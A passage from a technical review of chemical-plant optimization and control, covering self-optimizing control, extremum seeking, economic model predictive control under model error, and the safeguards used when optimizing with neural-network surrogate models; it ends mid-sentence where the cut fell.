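Noisy measurements can make selectors switch rapidly back and forth, though Skogestad writes that good design usually prevents this, citing more than 60 years of industrial use. A more basic limitation is that engineers must assign each constraint to one input. If that input has both MIN- and MAX-selectors, the scheme may fail to meet a constraint that a controller using several inputs together could meet. Bernardino and Skogestad showed in 2024 that selectors can achieve optimal steady-state operation if there are at least as many inputs as constraints. There are no such rules for more general cases, and Skogestad accepts that MPC or RTO is sometimes better and even simpler.

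The self-optimizing variables must change with the active constraints too. In the recycle plant of Jagtap and colleagues, two inputs remain free at a feed rate of 70, and the controllers use them to hold the reactor temperature and the concentration of one reactant in the reactor feed. At 100 only the concentration remains a self-optimizing variable, and at 170 neither does. Switching variables is manageable for a plant with a few regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Jäschke and colleagues also describe the simpler option of finding one set of variables that keeps the plant within all its limits for every expected disturbance. This costs some profit, and such a set may not exist.

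### Disturbances far from the design point

$F$ describes small changes around one operating point, so the loss can grow large when a disturbance moves the plant far from that point. Engineers can test a candidate over the full range by simulation. They can also simulate the plant at many operating points and fit a function of the measurements to the slope of the cost. If the fit is good, holding that function at zero keeps the plant close to its optimum over the whole range.

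Nonlinear functions have a problem of their own, which one of the survey's examples illustrates. The cost is $\tfrac12(u-d)^2$, the measurements are $y_1 = d + u/d$ and $y_2 = ud$, and the variable to hold at zero is

$$c = y_2 + 2y_1 - y_1^2 - 1.$$

It is zero at the optimum, $u = d$, for any disturbance. But if $d = 3$, it is also zero at $u = 12$, where the loss is 40.5. The measurements there are the same as at the optimum for $d = 6$, so any function of them has the same value in both cases. A controller set up for the correct solution would move the input away from 12, but if the input started above 12, the controller would keep increasing it until it reached a limit.

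*Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which a variable exists that keeps the plant optimal everywhere. It considers only steady state and notes that the available measurements may not be sufficient.

### A comparison with a fixed optimized set point

*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* learns the variable by trial and error on a simulated stirred reactor. The variable is

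$$c = u - f(y),$$

where $u$ is the opening of the coolant valve and $f$ is a neural network that takes the reactor and cooling-jacket temperatures as inputs. A conventional controller holds $c$ at zero. Training rewards the network for keeping the concentration of the reactant near its target with little coolant, while the feed temperature fluctuates randomly. An earlier method fitted $f$ to steady-state optima only.

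Over the last 10,000 steps of the test, the average penalty was 0.84 for the learned variable, 0.90 for the earlier method and 3.23 for the scheme labelled RTO. That scheme optimized the jacket temperature only once, for a feed temperature of 65.4 °C, and then held the jacket at 65.7 °C. The result is good evidence that jacket temperature is a poor variable to hold constant under fast disturbances, but it is little evidence of how RTO performs when it updates its set points.

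Training involves a search on a model, so errors in the model can affect $f$. The researchers tested fine-tuning on a reactor with a volume of 6.90 cubic metres instead of the model's 7.08. The pretrained network did better than one trained from scratch on the new reactor, but a 2.5% error in one parameter is a mild test.

### Extremum seeking

Extremum seeking, which estimates slopes by adding a small, slow wave to the input, needs no model of the plant. With the input at $u = \hat u + a\sin\omega t$, the measured profit is approximately

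$$\Phi(\hat u) + a\,\Phi'(\hat u)\sin\omega t.$$

The controller multiplies this by $\sin\omega t$ and averages the product over a full period, which gives $a\,\Phi'(\hat u)/2$. This average is positive below the optimum, where profit rises with the input, and negative above it, where profit falls as the input rises. The controller then moves $\hat u$ slowly in the direction of the estimated slope.

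The wave permanently reduces profit by a small amount. In the reagent example, where the curvature of profit is 4, an amplitude of 0.1 reduces average profit by 0.01, or 0.5% of the best profit.

According to Oliveira's *Extremum Seeking Control* (2026), the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc proposed extremum seeking for electric railways in 1922. Krstic and Wang proved in 2000 that it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum if the optimization is slow compared with the plant. A 1958 paper had already objected that the method would be impractically slow with many inputs and time lags. Oliveira replies that researchers have since extended it to long delays and several inputs, and that industry values it because it requires little prior knowledge.

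The objection still applies to slow plants. If the wave is five times slower than a plant that settles in five hours, and the optimization is five times slower again, the optimizer needs about five days to respond, while the Brazilian refineries changed their crude oil about once a week. Unlike most self-optimizing schemes, extremum seeking also requires a live measurement of profit or cost.

Jäschke and colleagues suggest combining self-optimizing variables with slow probing. The variables would handle the disturbances included in the model within minutes, and the probing would correct the set points for everything the model left out.

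### Online feedback optimization

Online feedback optimization uses part of a model, the sensitivity $\nabla h$, which is how much each output changes per unit change in each input. At each step the controller measures the outputs $y$ and uses $\nabla h$ to move the inputs in a direction that should improve the objective. Because the controller measures the outputs instead of predicting them with a model, they are within their limits once it settles, even if $\nabla h$ is somewhat wrong.

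A wrong sensitivity can still lead to the wrong optimum. In the reagent example, if the model puts the marginal yield at 3, the controller stops at the same wrong feed rate as constraint adaptation. Correcting the sensitivity requires varying the inputs enough to estimate it. *Persistently Exciting Online Feedback Optimization Controller with Minimal Perturbations* (2025) notes that operators may be reluctant to add random changes to a critical loop, and proposes a method that minimizes the disturbance.

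The step size and the relative scaling of the inputs also need tuning, and Zagorowska and colleagues automated this in 2026. In a numerical example with two inputs, their controller reached the optimum in 5 iterations instead of 82. On a simulated reactor that had to follow a changing concentration target, its error was about 25% lower than with the manual setting chosen after eight trial runs. On a new target, its error was 21% lower. One of the eight manual settings gave an even lower error on the original target, but it made the reactor oscillate. The controller took its sensitivities from the same equations as the simulated reactor, so the test included no model error. The method is not yet guaranteed to converge or stay within limits, and its robustness to noise is an open question.

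### Unmeasured limits and practical use

None of these feedback methods can hold a variable at its limit if the plant doesn't measure that variable. Engineers can control a related variable instead, such as a tray temperature in place of a purity, but the relation between the two comes from a model or from laboratory samples. If that relation is wrong, the controller holds the temperature accurately while the product fails its specification. The plant therefore needs a back-off from the limit to allow for this error, as it would with an optimizer.

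Chachuat and colleagues prefer modifier adaptation to direct feedback because its corrections are designed to satisfy the plant's own KKT conditions. This is an advantage when the model's structure is wrong and the plant stays undisturbed long enough to measure its gradients. Self-optimizing control is better suited to frequent disturbances that the model describes well.

Many plants already hold self-optimizing variables constant, such as the ratio between two flows, but engineers usually chose these variables from experience. Jäschke and colleagues listed dozens of simulation studies of systematic methods for choosing them, but knew of only one experiment, on a laboratory cooling system.

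A company can use feedback and an online optimizer together. RTO can update the set points of self-optimizing variables every few hours, and the choice of variables determines the loss between updates. In the small example, the average loss before the optimizer responds to a new disturbance is about 1 if the plant holds $20u$ constant and about 0.04 if it holds the null-space combination constant.

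## What changes when profit is optimized minute by minute?

An RTO system usually updates its set points every few hours. Many plants with MPC recalculate their economic targets every minute or two, using a small optimization just above the controller. Economic MPC makes profit the controller's objective. Both designs respond to disturbances sooner than RTO, but they also act on model errors sooner.

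### A linear program above a tracking controller

Kassmann, Badgwell and Hawkins, in *Robust steady-state target calculation for model predictive control*, describe the usual industrial arrangement. The MPC software first finds the most profitable steady state with a linear program, an optimization whose objective and limits are all linear. It then calculates how to move the plant there. The linear program chooses target inputs $u_s$ and outputs $y_s$:

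$$\max_{u_s,\,y_s}\; p^T y_s - c^T u_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_s = G u_s + b \;\text{ and limits on } u_s \text{ and } y_s.$$

Here $p$ contains the values of the products and $c$ the costs of feed and energy. $G$ contains the steady-state gains, meaning the final change in each output per unit change in each input. The bias $b$ is the latest difference between measured and predicted outputs. The tracking controller then minimizes the distance from the targets over a series of future steps $k$:

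$$\min \sum_k \lVert y_k - y_s \rVert_Q^2 + \lVert u_k - u_s \rVert_R^2 + \lVert \Delta u_k \rVert_S^2.$$

The weights $Q$, $R$ and $S$ penalize errors in the outputs, errors in the inputs and rapid moves. *Performance Analysis of LP-MPC Cascade Control Systems* (Nikandrov, 2007) uses this pair of objectives. Only the first objective includes money, so the tracking controller corrects a disturbance that temporarily raises profit as quickly as one that lowers it.

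### Profit along the whole trajectory

For economic MPC as Rawlings, Angeli and Bates (2012), in *Fundamentals of Economic Model Predictive Control*, define it, the problem in terms of profit is

$$\max \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \Phi(x_k, u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \quad g(x_k, u_k) \le 0.$$

The state $x_k$ describes the plant's condition at step $k$, including its levels, temperatures and compositions, and $f$ is the dynamic model. Profit made on the way to a steady state now counts as much as profit made at steady state.

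A tracking objective is designed to be lowest at its target. Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings (2012) point out in *On average performance and stability of economic model predictive control* that an economic cost need not be lowest at the best steady state. A plant may therefore earn more if it never settles at a steady state.

Suppose a one-tonne tank receives 1 tonne of feed an hour. A reactor draws up to 2 tonnes an hour from it, and a model gives the reactor's hourly profit as $u^2$ for a flow of $u$. The only steady flow is 1, which earns 1. Alternating between an hour at 2 and an hour at 0 earns 4 and 0, or 2 on average. But if the true profit is $\sqrt{u}$, the same cycle averages 0.71, less than the steady flow earns. Both formulas give a profit of 1 at the steady flow, so we can't tell from steady-state data which is right.

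Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller (2017), in *Economic Model Predictive Control*, call a plant optimally operated at steady state if no feasible trajectory has a lower long-run average cost than the best steady state. Write $\ell$ for cost and $(x_s, u_s)$ for that steady state. The property holds if there is a function $\lambda \ge 0$ for which every possible step satisfies

$$\lambda(x_{k+1}) - \lambda(x_k) \le \ell(x_k, u_k) - \ell(x_s, u_s).$$

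This condition is called dissipativity. Adding the inequalities for successive steps leaves $\lambda$ at the end minus $\lambda$ at the start on the left-hand side. The total saving compared with the steady state can therefore never exceed $\lambda(x_0)$, and the average saving per hour approaches zero as operation continues.

According to *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023), economic MPC generally converges to the best steady state if steady operation is optimal, and otherwise performs better by continuing to move. These results compare trajectories of the model, so they are weak evidence about a plant whose dynamics differ from the model's. In *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings consider constant movement acceptable for some chemical reactors but undesirable in other applications, and show how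 to force the plant to settle, with some loss of average performance.

### Wrong gains and wrong corners

Bias feedback, like constraint adaptation, corrects the model's predicted values but not its slopes, which here are the gains. If the gains are wrong, the linear program's solution may be at the wrong corner of the feasible region.

In the two-product plant, a tonne of either product uses one of the column's 10 units of capacity. The best corner is 6 tonnes of the first product and 4 of the second, which earns 2,600 dollars an hour. Suppose the model has the right margins but sets the first product's column load at 1.4 units a tonne. The linear program's first solution is 6 tonnes of the first product and 1.6 of the second. The measured load is 7.6 units instead of the predicted 10, so the bias becomes −2.4, and the next run gives 6 and 4 tonnes.

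If the model instead puts the first product's load at 1.6 units, that product appears to earn only 187.50 dollars per unit of column capacity, compared with 200 for the second. The program therefore picks none of the first product and 10 tonnes of the second, which earns 2,000 dollars. The predicted load is correct at that corner, so the bias is zero and feedback does not reveal the error. If the plant starts at the best corner, the bias is −3.6 and the program's next target is 13.6 tonnes of the second product. That is 36% more than the column can take, so the plant may also overload its column on the way to the wrong corner.

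Forbes and Marlin (1994), in *Model Accuracy for Economic Optimizing Controllers*, derived a criterion for whether an optimizer with bias feedback can find the plant's optimum. They showed that, with linear limits, bias feedback leads to the optimum if the model meets the criterion and the feedback path includes a suitable filter. In this example, the model meets the criterion if its value for the first product's load is below 1.5 units.

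An example from Kassmann and colleagues shows why the filter matters. An input and an output must both stay between −1 and 1, and the objective rewards a high output. The true gain is 2, but the model uses ½. The program first sets the input to 1, and the output rises to 2, twice its limit. The bias is now 1.5, so the program sets the input to −1, and the output falls to −2. The bias is then −1.5, so the program sets the input back to 1, and the cycle repeats.

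If the software applies only a quarter of each change in the bias, the input stays at 1 for a second step, then falls to 0.69 and then to 0.5. The output exceeds its limit in the first three steps and is exactly at the limit in the fourth. Kassmann and colleagues instead require the limits to hold for every gain in a range. With a range from ½ to 2, their program sets the input to 0.5 immediately. This works only if the true gain lies within the range, and a wider range makes the program more conservative.

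Small changes in a limit can also determine whether the targets settle. Nikandrov simulated a heavy-oil column with a model that overstated the effects of one input by 44% to 60% and understated those of the other two by 6% to 14%. With a lower limit of −0.5 on a bottom temperature, in scaled units, the plant settled after the second run of the linear program. With a limit of −0.4, every run sent the plant to a different steady state, and it never settled. Nikandrov suspected that the cause was the bottom temperature, which the bias update used but the controller did not hold at a target. With an exact model for that temperature, the plant settled, though slowly.

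Measurement noise also affects the input target through the bias. With a model gain of ½ and an active output limit, a change of 0.1 in the bias moves the input target by 0.2.

Perfect tracking does not help if the target is wrong. Shead, Muske and Rossiter note in *Conditions for which MPC fails to converge to the correct target* that the standard guarantees of tracking without offset assume no limits are active at steady state. In their simulations with limited inputs and wrong model gains, the plant reached the controller's target exactly, but another reachable point was closer to the desired set point. With one input and one output, the model needs only the correct sign of the gain to avoid this problem.

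Engineers usually estimate gains from plant tests, and the estimates may violate material balances. Control Global's *Model Predictive Control* warns that this creates "fictional degrees of freedom" for the linear program. Suppose two flows both equal $u_1 + u_2$, but the tests give the second flow as $u_1 + 1.02u_2$. Lowering $u_1$ by 50 and raising $u_2$ by 50 then appears to increase the second flow by 1 without changing the first. If the second flow is valuable, the program may make these large moves even though the actual flow doesn't increase.

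### Brief violations along a limit

Economic MPC can also settle at the wrong operating point, and it has to predict when the plant will reach a limit. The most profitable trajectory often reaches a limit as fast as possible and then runs along it.

Suppose a reactor heats by 2 degrees a minute at full power, and the controller plans to cut the power just as the temperature reaches its limit. If the real heater responds a minute later than the model predicts, the temperature overshoots by about 2 degrees. An error of 10% in the heating rate matters less, because the controller measures the temperature every minute and the last minute of heating adds only about 0.2 degrees of error. In both cases feedback then brings the temperature back within the limit, but whether a brief violation is acceptable depends on the limit.

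### Soft constraints and disturbance models

If the plant is already outside a limit, the optimization may have no solution, which leaves the controller with no move to make. Soft constraints prevent this by replacing $g \le 0$ with $g \le s$, where $s \ge 0$ is the violation, and subtracting a penalty $ws$ from profit. *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit* (2025) uses soft constraints to keep the problem solvable despite disturbances and model error.

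The weight $w$ has to exceed the limit's shadow price, or deliberate violations become profitable. In the cooling example, where the shadow price is 31.25 dollars per megawatt, a penalty of 20 dollars per megawatt leads to a feed rate of 84 tonnes an hour and a heat load 7.2 megawatts over the limit. A penalty of 40 dollars keeps the feed rate at 75 tonnes an hour. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the violation, some violation is always profitable, because the penalty's slope is zero at the limit.

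Soft constraints require no assumptions about the model's error, but they penalize only predicted violations. Gracia and colleagues therefore combined them with back-off and a disturbance estimate that removes steady offset.

Disturbance estimates also depend on assumptions. The usual bias treats the whole prediction error as a constant added to the output. Pannocchia and Rawlings (2001) showed in *Robustness of MPC and Disturbance Models for Multivariable Ill-conditioned Processes* that this approach isn't robust to model error in ill-conditioned processes, where some combinations of inputs have a much stronger effect than others. A model that adds the disturbance to the inputs was robust.

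### Tubes, scenarios and average limits

Tube MPC plans a central trajectory and surrounds it with a tube that contains every trajectory the assumed errors could cause. The whole tube must satisfy the limits. If errors can shift a temperature by up to 1 degree a minute and feedback removes half of any deviation each minute, the deviation can reach 1 degree after one minute, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. It can approach 2 degrees but not exceed it, so the planned temperature has to stay at least 2 degrees below its limit.

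This protection requires a known bound on the error. The tube in *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control* (2024) covers bounded disturbances and parameters within a known set, so any structural error must fit within the disturbance bound. In *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions*, Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2019) also assume bounded disturbances. They prove that the system converges close to an optimal region rather than to a single point, because the disturbances never stop.

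Learning the parameters during operation can improve profit without a tube if brief violations of the limits are tolerable. *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control for linear systems with performance guarantees* (2024) uses soft limits and guarantees that, if disturbances die out, long-run average performance is no worse than at a reference steady state, even if the initial parameters are wrong. Before then, the performance bound depends on the initial parameter error and the size of the disturbances.

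Scenario methods replace the continuous range of errors with a few cases. *Multistage Economic MPC for Systems with a Cyclic Steady State* (2025), which studies a gas network, minimizes a weighted average cost over a tree of possible parameter values. With three values at each of ten steps, the tree has 59,049 branches. Letting the values branch only at the first step reduces this to three branches, and the controller recalculates before the next move anyway. The method protects the plant only against errors included in the tree. If the plant is nonlinear, even a parameter value between two included values may cause a constraint violation.

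Other methods limit the average over time. If an impurity's daily average must not exceed 0.50% and it averages 0.52% in the first half of the day, it must average at most 0.48% in the second half. This suits products that are blended in a tank before sale.

*Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) tested a related method with deliberately wrong linear models. The simulated plant stayed the same, but each entry in the model's matrices was off by a random amount of up to 0.1, which made many of the models unstable. In every trial, the average violations stayed within their bounds, and costs were comparable to those with the exact model. The method allows occasional violations, so its guarantee does not apply to limits that the plant must never cross.

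Chance constraints depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. In 20 simulations of an economic controller with a learned batch model, *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* found no violations in the first batch with 95% chance constraints. Without chance constraints, large violations continued in later batches, even after the training data included actions that had caused violations. Both versions converged by about the seventh batch, with profits close to those of a controller that used the full model. With no violations in 20 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 14% of batches.

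### Adding modifiers to economic MPC

Margins keep the plant away from limits but don't correct the model's optimum. In *Economic MPC with modifier adaptation using transient measurements*, Oliveira-Silva, de Prada and colleagues (2023) added modifier adaptation, which uses measurements to correct the model's values and slopes, to an economic controller. Their objective counts profit only at the end of the prediction horizon, so the controller optimizes steady-state profit but not profit during transients.

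The software estimates the plant's slopes before the plant has settled. It extrapolates recent measurements to predict how profit would have changed without the latest moves, and attributes the rest of the change to those moves. When the researchers left out the extrapolation, the simulated plant settled at the wrong point because the software attributed the continuing drift in profit to inputs that had almost stopped moving.

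In the first simulation, the controller's model of the Williams-Otto reactor left out one of its components. Without active limits on the outputs, the uncorrected controller's model predicted a profit of 11,259 euros at its optimum, but the plant made only 8,686. With modifiers, the plant made 11,593 euros, more than the uncorrected model's predicted maximum. It settled in about 50 minutes, or 60 with measurement noise, compared with the 30 minutes the reactor itself takes to respond to a change. With limits on two concentrations, the modifiers raised profit by almost 20%.

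The second test used a laboratory plant with real water, pumps, heaters and cooling. A computer simulated the Van de Vusse reactions, in which the desired product can react further, and set the heaters to supply the heat of reaction. The controller chose the flows of reactant and coolant every 30 seconds. Its model left out one of the three reactions and simplified the heat transfer. The table gives the midpoints of the ranges reported at the end of each experiment.

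| | Uncorrected | With modifiers |
|---|---|---|
| No temperature limit: profit (€/min) | 27.6 | 32.8 |
| No temperature limit: coolant flow (L/min) | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| Limit of 38 °C: profit (€/min) | 9.3 | 21.5 |
| Limit of 38 °C: temperature (°C) | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| Limit of 38 °C: reactant flow (L/min) | 0.68 | 1.03 |

Profit rose by about 20% without the temperature limit and 130% with it. The larger gain came from correcting the model's overestimate of the reactor's temperature, which had made the uncorrected controller cut the reactant flow and keep the reactor almost 8 degrees below its limit. The temperature was measured, so ordinary feedback at the limit might have recovered much of that profit, but Oliveira-Silva and colleagues did not test this. Even with modifiers, the temperature stayed 0.7 degrees below the limit, probably because noise left errors in the estimated slopes. The experiments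 lasted long enough to show that the corrections work on real equipment, but not how well they work over months of changing feed.

Engineers can also tune the controller's objective instead of correcting its model. Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni prove that, if the mismatch between model and plant is bounded and some other conditions hold, some modified objective gives the best possible decisions for the real plant. Engineers don't know that objective in advance.

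## Is a neural-network model that fits well safe to optimize?

A close fit to plant data does not make a neural network safe to optimize. In simulations by Dake and colleagues, networks predicted a vinyl acetate plant's concentrations to within a few percent, but the operating points chosen using them lost more than half of the achievable profit in the worst case.

### The vinyl acetate test

The simulated plant makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues, from ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen. A side reaction burns some of the ethylene to carbon dioxide and water. The optimizer chooses three feed rates, the fraction of gas to recycle and the reactor temperature. Dake and colleagues used the plant's own equations to search for the most profitable settings from many starting points. They found only one optimum, with no direction in which profit was flat. So if a model misses the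 optimum, the reason can't be that other settings are equally profitable.

The data came from applying 200 random combinations of inputs and recording the concentrations leaving the reactor. Temperature varied by up to 10% around its best value, and the other inputs by up to 30%. The optimizer later searched the same ranges, so it never had to extrapolate. Operators of real plants would rarely permit such large test moves.

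The hybrid models kept the known mass balances and used neural networks only for the two reaction rates, while the black-box models learned the reactor's whole behaviour from data. In each of six cases, the researchers trained 20 networks from different random initial weights and optimized each network from three starting points. The validation error in the table is the typical error on held-out data, as a percentage of the mean concentration. The loss compares the plant's profit at the recommended point with its best possible profit.

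| Model | Training data | Validation error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | reaction rates | 0.7% | found the optimum every time |
| Hybrid | concentrations, starting from the rate-trained weights | 1.5% | near-zero loss only occasionally |
| Hybrid | concentrations | 2.2% | large losses that varied with the starting point |
| Hybrid | concentrations with 1% noise | 2.2% | worst loss just over 30% |
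| Black-box | concentrations | 4.8% | larger losses than the hybrids |
| Black-box | concentrations with 1% noise | 4.8% | worst loss over 50% |

Only the networks trained on reaction rates were reliable, and plants usually can't measure those rates directly.

A control experiment used rate equations of the correct form with nine unknown parameters. When fitted to about 0.25% of the data, these equations led to a loss of less than 0.001% without noise and 1.28% with 1% noise. The data therefore contained enough information to find the optimum, and the networks trained on rates show that a network of this size could represent them. The hard part was learning the rates from concentrations. Concentrations depend on both the reactions and the recycle flows, so very different rate functions can produce nearly the same concentrations. The hybrid models' concentration predictions looked equally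 good on a plot, but their rate predictions got steadily worse down the table.

The training algorithm added to the error. In the second case, training began with weights that already gave the right optimum. Adam, a standard algorithm that takes steps based on small batches of data, moved the network away from those weights, and a second algorithm brought it only part of the way back. A lower learning rate kept the network closer to them, but this helps only when training starts from the right weights.

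### How a small error moves the optimum

Suppose a model's predicted profit is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the search region, and $\hat u$ is the point with the highest predicted profit. The model can underrate the plant's true optimum by $\varepsilon$ and overrate $\hat u$ by $\varepsilon$, so

$$\Phi_p(u_p^*) - \Phi_p(\hat u) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

In the vinyl acetate plant, a 1% error in predicted revenue is an error of about 13.5% in predicted profit, which allows a loss of up to 27%. The validation errors don't translate directly into this bound, because they are averages and describe concentrations, but errors of 2% to 5% still allow large losses.

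The bound holds only if the optimizer finds the model's highest peak. Most solvers for large problems climb to a nearby peak and stop there. In the reagent example, the true profit is $4u - 2u^2$, with a maximum of 2 at $u = 1$. Suppose the model adds a small ripple:

$$\Phi(u) = 4u - 2u^2 + 0.02\cos(100u).$$

The error never exceeds 1% of the best profit, but the slope of the error reaches 2, which creates 17 peaks between $u = 0.5$ and $u = 1.5$. A solver that starts at 1.5 stops at about 1.49, where the plant earns 24% less than it could. Searching all the peaks would limit the loss to 2%.

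False peaks also appeared in the vinyl acetate test, where the same search found one optimum in the plant but many in the trained models. Dake and colleagues report the losses separately for each starting point, so part of the loss may come from solvers that stopped at a false peak when the model's highest peak was in a better place. At one of these false optima, the model's profit curved upward in some directions and downward in others. Modifier adaptation would fail there too, because it corrects a model's slopes but not its curvature.

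### Would other plants lose as much?

The losses look large as percentages of profit because the plant's profit is only 7.4% of revenue. A 30% loss of profit is 2.2% of revenue, and a 50% loss is 3.7%. If profit were 30% of revenue, the same dollar losses would be about 7% and 12% of profit.

The benchmark also has no minimum production rate, so the optimizer could move all five inputs freely. An optimizer has less freedom at a plant that runs at measured limits, so the benchmark is a harsher test than such a plant would be. However, none of the benchmark's limits depends on a prediction, so it does not measure how often these networks would cause violations.

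The conditions were otherwise favourable, since the researchers knew every concentration leaving the reactor and no unmeasured disturbance changed the plant. They suggest forcing the learned rates to rise with temperature, or limiting how sharply the network can vary, but tested neither remedy. They also recommend that anyone offering a data-driven optimizer first show that it recovers the known optimum of a benchmark like theirs. This tests model adequacy directly, although passing doesn't guarantee success on another plant.

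### Keeping the optimizer near the data

Plant records usually cover much less of the search region than the vinyl acetate data did, because operators move inputs together and many combinations never occur. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020), Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues call the region with dense enough data the model's validity domain and constrain the optimization to stay within it.

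The simplest constraint keeps each input $x_i$ between its lowest and highest recorded values:

$$x_i^{\min} \le x_i \le x_i^{\max}.$$

These bounds take almost no computation but ignore how the inputs vary together. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict critics' scores for wine from chemical measurements, then searched for the wine with the highest predicted score. The optimizer combined high acidity with high pH, although more acid normally lowers the pH. Each value was within its own range, but no wine in the data had a similar combination.

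The Mahalanobis distance takes correlation into account. With $\bar x$ as the average of the data and $C$ as its covariance matrix, the constraint is

$$\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^T C^{-1}(x-\bar x)} \le \gamma.$$

Suppose feed rate and temperature have a correlation of 0.9. A point with both inputs two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If the temperature is instead two standard deviations below average, the distance is 8.9. A common cutoff for two inputs is 2.4, so the constraint allows the first point and excludes the second. But the constraint describes the data as an ellipse, and fits poorly if the data have another shape.

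The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point $x_j$. A point $x$ lies inside it if

$$x = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1, \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Constraining the optimizer to the convex hull of the training data requires one weight per data point, which can be slow for large data sets. The hull also includes any empty space between the points. If a plant has run only at 60 and 100 tonnes an hour, the hull includes 80. A single faulty record can also enlarge the hull.

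A one-class support vector machine can follow curved edges and gaps. It places a smooth bump on selected data points, called support vectors, and requires the weighted sum of the bumps to exceed a threshold:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\gamma\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2\right) \ge \rho.$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_j$ and the threshold $\rho$, but the user has to choose the bump width through $\gamma$. Bumps that are too wide fill real gaps in the data, and bumps that are too narrow exclude good operating points between the data points.

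Schweidtmann and colleagues compared the last two methods by minimizing a network's prediction of a known function. On banana-shaped data, the hull led to a point outside the data where the prediction was wrong by 8.52. The error with the support vector machine was 0.11. On oval data the errors were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.14. On data that filled a box, noisy outliers stretched the hull, and the error was 2.14 with the hull and 0.07 with the support vector machine.

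A proposed test of the data's shape selects the support vector machine if the data has holes or separate clusters, and the hull otherwise. But the test doesn't detect curved edges, so it would select the hull for the banana-shaped data, where the hull did worst. The support vector machine's extra computing time is little reason to prefer the hull, since with an efficient formulation each optimization took at most 0.75 seconds with the support vector machine and at most 0.11 seconds with the hull.

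Shi and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing these and other constraints on 210 problems. The last column gives the average reduction in prediction error at the chosen point, compared with simple input bounds.

| Constraint | Cost in the optimization | Blind spot | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest: random splits must not separate $x$ from the data too quickly | a yes-or-no variable for each end branch of each tree | depends on a chosen number of splits | 81.6% |
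| One-class support vector machine | a nonlinear term per support vector | depends on the chosen width | 75.2% |
| Nearest neighbours: average distance to the $K$ closest points at most $\gamma$ | yes-or-no variables for each data point | may treat outliers as good data | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | one quadratic constraint | data that don't form an ellipse | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | a weight per data point | gaps, holes and outliers | 49.9% |
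| Principal components: $x$ must lie close to a plane through the data | one quadratic constraint | points far away along the plane | 23.3% |

This ranking may not carry over to plants. The researchers centred their data on the true optimum, which favours any method that keeps the optimizer near the middle of the data. A plant's most profitable point may lie at the edge of its recorded data. Many of the models also fitted poorly, and even the best explained less than half of the variation in held-out data.

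The constraint should cover measured disturbances as well as set points. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) makes this point for medical treatments, where the hull has to include both the patient's characteristics and the doses. A plant may have plenty of data on a high feed rate in winter but none with the warmer cooling water of summer.

A validity domain also excludes good operating points where the plant has never run. It would not have prevented the vinyl acetate losses, because the optimizer there was already searching within the range of the data.

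### Ensembles and confidence scores

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. Where they disagree, at least some must be wrong, so the optimizer can subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$\max_u \; \bar\Phi(u) - \kappa\, s(u),$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the average predicted profit, $s$ is the standard deviation between the models' predictions and $\kappa$ sets the caution. For a predicted limit, the optimizer can instead require a share $1-\alpha$ of the $P$ models to predict that the limit holds:

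$$\frac{1}{P}\,\#\{i : \hat g_i(u) \le 0\} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Both rules put every model into the optimization problem, so 20 networks make it roughly 20 times as large. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) warns that large ensembles quickly become intractable and proposes a method that needs at most two models. Conformal methods use errors on held-out data to calculate a margin that covers a chosen share of new cases. The usual guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones. The point an optimizer selects may not, so the guarantee needs further assumptions to apply there.

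An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its models share. Suppose 20 networks' profit predictions average 1,000 dollars an hour with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, but all the predictions are about 80 dollars too high. With $\kappa = 2$, the penalized prediction is 990 dollars an hour, but the plant earns only about 920.

The concentration predictions in the vinyl acetate test showed this weakness. In each case, the 20 networks' predictions were so close that the band between them was barely visible on a plot. This may be partly because the networks had the same structure and were trained on the same data in the same order. Predictions from networks trained on different samples of the data might have differed more, but Dake and colleagues did not test this.

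But the networks' recommended set points differed widely. Engineers can check for this without knowing the plant's optimum by optimizing each network separately from several starting points. Widely scattered set points are a clear warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models with the same structural error can lead to the same wrong set points.

Some networks also estimate how reliable their predictions are at each point. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, used such a network to design glider wings and required a confidence of at least 0.6 under the flight conditions each design would meet. Without this constraint, the predicted objective for a short landing (lower is better) was 17% lower, but confidence fell almost to zero and the wing's upper and lower surfaces crossed, so it could not be built. The aerodynamic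 simulator failed to converge at 92% of the conditions near the flight path, and at the others the network's median error was 13%. With the constraint, the median error was 3.5%.

### Checking each step against a simulator

If a detailed simulator exists but is too slow to optimize directly, a surrogate can propose points for the simulator to check. Hameed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Trust-region Funnel Algorithm for Grey-Box Optimisation*, do this for problems in which some equations are known and a simulator $t(w)$ supplies the rest. In each iteration, the software runs the simulator at a few points within a radius $\sigma$ of the current inputs and fits a local model $r(w)$. The model must satisfy

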